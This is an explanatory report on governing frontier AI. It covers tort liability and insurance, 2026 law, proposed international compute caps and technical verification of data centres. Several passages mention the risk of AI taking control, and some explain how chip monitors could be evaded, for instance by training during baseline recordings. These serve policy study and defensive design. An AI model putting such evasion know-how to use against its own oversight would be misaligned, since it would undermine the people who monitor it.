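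The remedy also depends on smaller accidents happening first. One reader of Weil's proposal worried that a developer would work to prevent these embarrassing accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Under the formula, awards grow as accidents become rarer, which removes much of this incentive. But if the developer cut the chance of the smaller accident from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the award would rise to $20 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. Weil concedes that his approach would not work well against dangers that give little warning.

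Estimating the catastrophic risk would be harder still. Weil imagines juries relying on experts who test how likely a model is to be capable of causing a particular catastrophe, and how likely it is to do so if it can. Small differences in their estimates would greatly change the award. If society values each life at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion, but at one in a billion the expected loss is $80 million.

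American law would have to change first. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and none has based them on a disaster that did not happen. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The $1 billion award in the example is twenty times the victims' losses. Weil thinks legislation is the most likely route. It would also let developers know the rule before the first accident.

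Legislation could also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer that its system was safe enough to cover. This would restrain an overconfident company that expected no accidents and so ignored the threat of damages. Weil has kept to this plan. The Harvard College (2026) notice for his February talk lists the same three parts: strict liability, insurance and punitive damages.

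Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see a smaller role for liability, filling gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges several gaps in what liability can do. Victims are unlikely to win damages for diffuse harms such as election misinformation, and they could not sue a company for publishing research that helped its rivals catch up and so made the whole race more reckless. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. Liability also gives companies too little reason to do safety research that benefits everyone, since rivals can use the results without paying.

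### Can liability stop a race to deploy?

Damages might be too small to matter if the winner of an AI race gained overwhelming power. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals, each ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all human cognitive work). The first to deploy wins the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same disaster if it is not.

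Suppose the prize is worth $500 billion, deployment costs $50 billion, and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A disaster would cost each rival $3 trillion. If the leader deploys, it can expect to gain $400 billion from the prize, lose $600 billion from disaster and pay $50 billion for deployment, a net loss of $250 billion. If it waits and its rival deploys instead, it still expects to lose $600 billion and wins nothing. It therefore does $350 billion better by deploying first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed.

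The size of the disaster does not affect this choice. If it doubled to $6 trillion, each option would become $600 billion worse, and the advantage of going first would still be $350 billion. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Liability that only the leader pays does not cancel out. These are the leader's options in billions of dollars, with and without a liability of $2 trillion for deploying an unsafe system:

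| | It deploys first | It waits and the rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | −250 | −600 |
| $2 trillion liability | −650 | −600 |

Any liability above $1.75 trillion would remove the reason to go first in this example. Tan also calculates that a liability of twice what a disaster would cost each rival, or $6 trillion here, would make a rival deploy only when the two together could expect to benefit.

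Tan admits that nobody could put up such a sum or collect damages after an existential disaster. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance, either with an independent custodian or through catastrophe bonds, and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate. Tan argues that this could still deter existential disasters, because the same flaws cause both survivable and existential failures, and a developer cannot tell beforehand which kind will occur. Partial deposits would also help, though a developer might willingly lose one to gain total dominance.

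In Tan's equations, a developer pays liability only if its system turns out to be unsafe. Here it would lose the deposit for deploying without a certificate, which is closer to a fine. Because the loss would be certain, a deposit of just over $350 billion would be enough in the example. That is still more than most companies could raise, and the remedy would depend on how well the certificate measured safety.

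The cancellation effect also assumes, pessimistically, that a rival will deploy if the leader waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a company's restraint can persuade its rival to hold back too. If the leader's waiting led the rival to wait as well, the leader would get zero instead of losing $600 billion, and the size of the disaster would again affect its decision. The rivals in Tan's model are also sovereign states, and a court could not easily force them to deposit anything.

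Tan's other remedy is for the winner to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive 48 per cent of it for the two rivals to be as cautious as is best for them together. An almost equal split would be hard to negotiate, but unlike damages, it would not depend on proving what went wrong.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system does not have to prove that its maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective or that it caused the injury, if the claimant shows this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

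The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses or property used only for business, so a bank could not use it to recover money stolen in an AI-assisted attack. Companies can also usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a lot for AI, because developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does.

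Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims against AI companies. Without it, claims that product liability doesn't cover still depend on each country's own law.

The United States relies mainly on state liability law, which courts are now applying to AI. A mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her case to proceed and treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never produced a verdict. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide at age 16, alleging negligence and defective design. OpenAI denies responsibility.

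Juries can also divide blame between a company and a user. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver had been using its Autopilot system. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict.

Companies have sometimes tried to blame the software itself. After Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares, the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and made the airline compensate the passenger. California has since passed a law that stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

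Bills in Congress differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. The RISE Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, as long as the developers publish technical information about those tools. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. That wording would seem to cover a model that broke into a stranger's computers while carrying out a task, but perhaps not a break-in by a criminal who deliberately used a model for that purpose.

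None of these laws or lawsuits solves the problem of a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes. The cases so far concern individual injuries, and large developers can easily afford the damages.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers set premiums by studying past losses, and AI has a short record of them. They also worry that one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Several large insurers had already asked regulators for permission to add their own exclusions.

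Specialist cover for losses that insurers can measure is growing. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and since 2025 businesses have been able to buy policies covering losses from chatbot mistakes at Lloyd's of London. Some insurers test a system before they cover it, which gives its developer a reason to fix faults. But these policies are far too small for a catastrophe. OpenAI had reportedly arranged at most $300 million of cover for AI risks by late 2025. Even the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had combined capital of only about $700 billion in 2024, less than a $1 trillion disaster would cost.

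One way to provide more cover is to pool liability across an industry, as American nuclear operators do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law then caps the industry's liability, but as Kierans and colleagues observe, the cap does not limit the harm. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ten times that $16 billion.

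Shared payment also gives companies a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the mutual company that insures their property takes the institute's ratings into account. If the hundred developers each pledged their $10 billion to a common fund, the fund could cover the whole $1 trillion. One developer's shortcut would then cost the others a combined $99 million in expected payments, so they would want to inspect that developer and charge it for the risk.

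Five frontier developers worth $10 billion each could raise only $50 billion in this way. A shortcut would cost the fund $5 million in expected payments, still less than the $10 million the shortcut earned. Richer developers could raise more, but they would have to let inspectors chosen by their competitors see their most valuable secrets. Kierans and colleagues suggest capping the liability of developers that obtain a federal safety certificate. A cap might persuade developers to accept inspection, but it would also reduce what they stood to lose from any danger the inspectors missed.

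## Proposals for an international limit on AI computing power

Courts and insurers can restrain only the companies within their reach, and a government cannot restrain another country's developers. Several groups have therefore drafted agreements between states. The main ones limit computing power, or compute, because governments can measure it. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

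### Why count chips

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialized chips that few companies can make. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells a machine needed to print them. China has a smaller supply chain of its own. Inspectors at a few factories could record most new chips before anyone bought them.

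Existing chips are harder to trace. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses so much land and electricity that it is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect one with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

Governments would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Developers do know roughly how many arithmetic operations the training will take. The United States already uses export controls on chips to influence AI development. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, traces these controls partly to the idea that restricting chips can restrict AI. The controls may make China suspicious of any new scheme for tracking chips.

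### A draft agreement to halt

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely. They expect this could take decades. Under their draft, a council made up at first of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. The draft sorts training by size:

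| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, to modify a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ban starts well below the current frontier, at about a third of the operations that DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024.

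Within 120 days, each government would also have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models under inspection.

According to the draft's calculations, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could therefore exceed the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days, but it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, the level at which California's safety law begins to apply. Setting the limit so low gives inspectors time to find small hidden sites before those sites can catch up with the frontier.

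The draft would also forbid work on more efficient AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It is the most coercive of the recent proposals, with its bans, inspectors and provision for military strikes.

### Plan A, a managed slowdown

The forecasters who proposed the domestic speed limits described earlier published an international plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a forecast.

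Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains the steps. The two governments tell chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that each side lets the other audit. Companies keep training models and selling access to them, but both governments cap the models' capabilities and raise the cap at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

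The project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a secret programme using the remaining chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This second estimate is much less certain than it sounds. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the project's members had different intuitions about covert programmes and remain substantially uncertain.

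Plan A is less coercive than the proposed halt because it lets AI development continue and lets each government regulate its own companies. It still depends on a compulsory ceiling and on control of nearly every advanced chip.

### A cap on research computing

A government or company could adopt a third proposal without waiting for a treaty. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that AI companies log every job their chips run, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Companies would then limit the share of their computing power used to improve capabilities, perhaps to 15 per cent. They could use the rest to serve customers or study safety.

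In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research. A 15 per cent cap would cut this to less than a quarter of the original amount. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts towards the cap, so a company could not avoid it by relabelling experiments.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the year to negotiate Plan A or the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

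A percentage cap also allows more research compute as companies buy more chips. If the company in the example doubled its total compute every year, 15 per cent of the total would match its original research budget after about two years. Governments that wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the number of chips as well.

Companies could begin by voluntarily disclosing how much computing power they use. A company that published audited figures could prove to rivals and recruits that it had slowed down. At this stage, the proposal would change companies' incentives without coercing them. It would become coercive if a government made the cap compulsory, though companies could still sell unlimited access to their existing models.

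### Reasons to join, stay and comply

The three proposals differ most in what they offer governments and what they threaten:

| | Draft halt | Plan A | Research cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Members may buy and run AI chips | A guaranteed tie for China; model access, data centres and a share of AI wealth for other countries | Income from the compute that companies no longer spend on research |
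| Sanctions | Chip embargo, then trade and asset restrictions and visa bans | No chips for unlicensed buyers | None unless a government makes the cap law |
| Force | Sabotage, seizure or military strikes | Destruction of the violator's newer chips | None |

China has an obvious reason to accept Plan A, because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two unequal states, that the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning a race, the race carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster, and winning safely is worth 1. An agreement that removed the danger and gave each side an even chance would raise the weaker state's expected prize from 0.10 to 0.50. The leader's would fall from 0.75 to 0.50, so the leader would gain only if the harm it would suffer in a disaster were more than about 1.7 times the value of winning. An American government that doubted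 the danger would see Plan A as a gift to China. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft, too, would give up the American lead.

For most other countries, the main benefit of joining the halt is avoiding a penalty. They can buy AI chips today, and the draft would let them continue only if they joined. The ozone treaty's trade rules worked similarly. Plan A would give these countries a new claim on the wealth that American and Chinese AI produces, but they would have to trust two much stronger governments to keep paying.

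A chip embargo would least affect a country with its own chip factories, so China has to be a founding member of the agreement. The agreement must also cover Taiwan's factories, but China does not recognize Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors without belonging to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

Further sanctions might not stop a determined government. North Korea left that treaty and went on building nuclear weapons despite United Nations sanctions. Under the draft, the council can call for sanctions or order a surprise inspection only if all its members agree, so either the United States or China could block action against itself. A refusal to admit inspectors would itself be a warning, however.

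Any member with credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment without the council's approval. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. A small country would have to take such a threat seriously, but force is least useful against the United States and China, the two members that matter most, because neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war.

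Under a slowdown, companies would keep installing chips that they could not use to advance the frontier of AI. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that this stock could make a later race much faster. For example, a country that had 1 million advanced chips when the agreement began and 20 million when it quit ten years later could put 20 times as much computing power into research as it could have at the start. Plan A tries to solve this problem by making the chips easy to destroy.

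*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI 2027 project, describes a proposed remedy called "mutually assured compute destruction". New American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a coded signal, and new Chinese chips would depend on a signal from the United States in the same way. The two countries might also build their new data centres where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. In the summary's example, a country that broke the agreement would fall back to about 1 million chips.

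This would give both governments a strong reason to stay. It would also let a rival, or a hacker who stole the codes, shut down a large part of the economy, and a false alarm could do as much damage as a real violation. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot explain why a state should keep accepting the agreement as the balance of power shifts. The threat to the chips gives states a reason once the chips are installed, but it cannot persuade a government to install them.

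The research cap requires much less of a government, but gives no other country a reason to follow. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. A cap would slow American research without stopping it, so the lead would last longer than a year, but not long enough for safety work that takes many years.

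### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. At earlier talks in New York, their economic officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

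The passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two announcements are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither passage promises to limit chips or training. Scher and colleagues list communication channels such as a hotline among the early steps towards their agreement, along with notice of large training runs and confidential reports on where data centres are. These last two steps would give each government much more information about the other's progress than a hotline used only after something has gone wrong.

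During the visit, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Xi's remark is compatible with a treaty but does not commit China to anything. Chinese scholars have gone further in calling for cooperation. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, argues that China and the United States should develop and govern AI together. It has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019.

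China's economic aims could make an agreement easier or harder to reach. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and services, not to build artificial general intelligence. If so, they would lose little by forgoing superintelligence. But they would want plenty of chips for factories and hospitals, and might resist a register of every cluster worth half a million dollars or more. China would at least have officials able to run such a register, since it already requires companies to register and test their models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

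Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a more modest bargain in which the two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared. They would not have to agree on how fast AI should advance in normal times, but they would have to agree that a warning sign had appeared, and the country that was ahead would have the most to lose by admitting it.

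### Why a fixed threshold covers less each year

Better algorithms would erode these thresholds, just as they would erode a compute quota. Scher and colleagues use an estimate, from a 2024 study, that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. For a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today, that would mean:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
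|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After five years, the owner of an unregistered cluster could train this model in three days without anyone's approval. In a little over four years, a developer could stay within the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations and still match a larger model that takes 10²⁶ today.

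Progress may now be faster than the 2024 estimate. METR found that the pace of overall improvement at Anthropic had doubled, which is not a measure of efficiency alone. But if efficiency were also improving twice as fast, the operations needed would fall ninefold each year, and four years of progress would take two. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

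Copying through distillation also weakens the threshold. A developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and the operations used to train the stronger model do not count towards the new model's total. This helps followers catch up with the frontier but does little to help them pass it. Copying would therefore be less of a problem under an international halt than under a purely American slowdown, because a halt would stop everyone from producing stronger models to copy.

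Existing models would remain. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. The draft addresses this with a lower limit on modifying old models, but 16 H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks.

### Lower thresholds, research limits and their cost

The simplest reply is to lower the thresholds every year. If efficiency tripled annually, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Officials would then be registering single chips that cost about $30,000, and eventually ordinary home computers. Monitoring would extend from data centres to what people do on their own computers, which would be surveillance. Scher and colleagues doubt that such surveillance would be possible and consider it morally undesirable.

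They propose to restrict research mainly to avoid this outcome. If nobody discovers better methods, the thresholds can stay where they are. But restricting research moves some of the monitoring from machines to people. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Members would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work.

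Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Monitoring these people would affect far fewer people than monitoring everyone who owns a computer, but it would be much more intrusive than weighing halibut at a dock. It might also fail, because a few people with ordinary equipment could make an important discovery. In the United States, a ban on publishing could violate the right to free speech. The government has long claimed that some privately produced nuclear research is secret from the moment it exists, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

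Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to research. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms, so none could profit from keeping a discovery to itself. That reduces the reward for finding better methods without policing what researchers discuss, but a secret programme could also use every published discovery. Astral Codex Ten accepts that chips and algorithms will keep improving, and argues that governments should therefore finish what they want to do under the agreement within a decade or two. Accepting this progress makes the plan less intrusive, but the plan then works only if the safety problem is solved in time.

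The halt also assumes that today's models are fairly safe to run. That was plausible in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's help with research. Scher and colleagues had warned that limits on training would not be enough once models could do a substantial part of AI research. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips in a data centre were doing, even when they were only running a finished model.

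## Checking data centres without watching people

Counting chips is much easier than learning what they are doing. The same chip can answer customers' questions one day and help train a prohibited model the next, and it looks no different. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School, concluded that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Several of its assumptions were pessimistic, for example that developers could train large models across many small sites, and that armies and spies would use AI for secret work that the rules still had to cover. Even so, its conclusion is a forecast about systems that nobody had yet tested.

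### What an inspector has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four parts. An inspector has to confirm that a company's account of its computing is true, that the work it describes is allowed, that its known data centres did no other large-scale computing, and that it has no hidden data centres.

A government that wants to cheat will do so wherever inspection is weakest. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false accounts, forbidden work and secret use of known sites, but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres. The government would then build a hidden data centre, and its chance of being caught would be 20 per cent, even if inspectors could catch 99 per cent of the other violations.

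Several methods aimed at the same weakness work better than one. Three methods that each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation will together expose it 87.5 per cent of the time, provided that defeating one does not make it easier to defeat the others.

Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and would settle for making cheating detectable and the consequences serious enough to deter it. The certainty required depends on the agreement. A company that slightly exceeds a cap on research computing without anyone noticing does little harm, but under a ban on superintelligence, a single undetected project could be fatal.

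The table lists the main methods, roughly from the least intrusive to the most:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | What it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites and their growth | Small sites; what any site computes | Almost nothing private | In use |
| Chip sales records | Who bought how many chips | Smuggled and resold chips | Companies' purchases | Records exist, but no international register |
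| On-site inspection | The number and location of chips | What the chips compute | A site's layout and security | Possible wherever governments allow it |
| Devices on cables or chips | Whether activity fits the operator's account | Activity disguised as permitted work | Depends on the design | Designs and small tests |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether the operator did what it declared | Rare or small violations | Models and data, unless a secure facility protects them | Research |
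| Interviews and whistleblowing | Violations that employees know about | Small, loyal teams | Employees | Could start quickly |

### Satellites, electricity and sales records

An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment without the owner's help, much as radar images reveal fishing vessels that do not broadcast their positions. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts, so it would not stand out from an ordinary factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, because finding a data centre reveals little about how its owner uses it.

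Records of chip sales can lead inspectors to smaller sites. They are also less sensitive than records of what the chips do, because knowing where a company keeps its chips does not give a rival the company's models. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

Even a small gap in the records can matter. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could trace 98.5 per cent of the world's chips. If there were 10 million chips, 150,000 would still be untraced. Harack and colleagues add that the best graphics chips sold to consumers are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. Leaving these out of a register would miss some of the world's computing power, but including them would bring in a great many people who play video games.

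### Inspectors in the building

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for lessons in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear technology to military use. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and return without warning to see whether any were missing.

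Nuclear inspectors can measure the difference between uranium enriched for a bomb and reactor fuel, but a chip carries no physical trace of having trained a forbidden model. Visits alone are therefore enough only for a crude rule such as a shutdown, since an inspector can easily tell whether a building full of chips is running. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, so in this case closer monitoring would make the agreement less coercive.

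Inspectors may also be spies. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from advanced military equipment, so that a visit to a data centre does not reveal the equipment.

### Devices that monitor chips

In August, Perrigo's TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) reported that a small group of engineers was working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. The wider field is growing, and in May more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them (FAR.AI, *AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

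Engineers could build monitoring into the chips or add it with separate devices. Building it in would probably need the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would take several years to make up much of the world's supply. Harack and colleagues also note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a government could not be sure that a rival's chip had no hidden functions. They think engineers could design and install separate devices much faster, perhaps within several months of focused work, using simpler parts that both sides could examine.

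Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one such device. A GPU, the type of chip most often used for AI, draws electric current in different patterns when it trains a model, runs a finished one or sits idle. Kimpson used a sensing coil outside the wire to record 23.4 hours of current. A detector learned only the patterns of permitted work, which in this test meant idling and running finished models, and flagged anything unfamiliar.

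The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded intervals of prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between training and permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are good results, but a large data centre would be a harder test. If each of 100,000 chips produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish the true rate, and a working system could combine readings from many chips. Even so, inspectors should ask about an alarm before imposing a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the chips.

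Kimpson also found a more serious weakness. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording their sample of permitted work, the detector may learn to treat training as normal. It can then raise no alarm at all during later hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing during the recording, which is the problem the device was supposed to solve. They might be able to do this by supervising a short recording very closely.

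A detector that flags all training suits a rule that bans training at a site. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that a rule allowing some training is harder to check because inspectors must confirm that the training stayed within its limits. Interest is growing in the easier task of confirming that chips run only permitted models. Plan A would begin with this task, and the engineering firm Amodo has been working on it. Lui warns against relying on this approach alone, which would support a pause better than a managed slowdown.

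### Recording what leaves the site

A device on the network could provide more detailed evidence. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose one that would process everything entering or leaving a data centre and compute a hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash, and it is not practical to recover the data from the hash.

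The inspector would receive only the hashes, but could later choose some at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. An operator that had since altered its records could not produce matching data. Neither government would have to trust the other's electronics, because a passive splitter on the optical cable would let the operator see everything the inspector received. The device would also rewrite incidental details of each message, such as its exact timing, where an operator might hide information.

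The inspector would not need to check every record. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one, whether the site has produced a million records or a trillion. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect widespread cheating, but it is likely to miss a rare violation, however serious.

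Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for a device that would catch forbidden results leaving a data centre, and they expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would not directly detect a forbidden computation whose results stayed inside, and it could not find a hidden data centre. Someone would also have to make sure that no unmonitored cable or transmitter connected the building to the outside.

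### Repeating some of the work

A hash can show that a company has not changed its records since it made them, but the records may have been false from the start. To check for this, inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how this could support "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator tries to show that it had too little unexplained chip time to have committed a violation.

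Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide about 88 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden training run would take 5 million. To show that no such run took place, the operator has to account for more than 94 per cent of its chip time. If better algorithms cut the run to a third of that size, as they might within a year, that share rises to more than 98 per cent. Inspectors' methods have to become more precise every year to keep up with improvements in algorithms.

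Repeating the work is also technically difficult, because the same model can give slightly different answers when it runs again, and inspectors have to distinguish this harmless variation from cheating. They also need somewhere to repeat it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together, so that it could process each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such trusted infrastructure "a tall order", and no rival powers have built a centre of this kind.

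### Confirming a claim without revealing the model

Inspectors cannot rerun a model's computations without its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so no company would willingly give them to a rival government.

Sealed hardware could let the inspectors test a model without seeing it. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on encrypted data and keeps the data hidden even from the chip's owner. Both sides would first read the program. The company would then supply its model and the inspectors would supply their tests, both encrypted. The chip would run the tests and release only the result, with a digital signature showing that the agreed program had produced it.

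A test that can return only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit of information. A thousand tests would reveal at most a thousand bits, while the weights of a large model can take up trillions. The company therefore knows that the tests cannot extract its model even if it never sees the questions, and the inspectors can keep the questions secret so that the company cannot prepare for them. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

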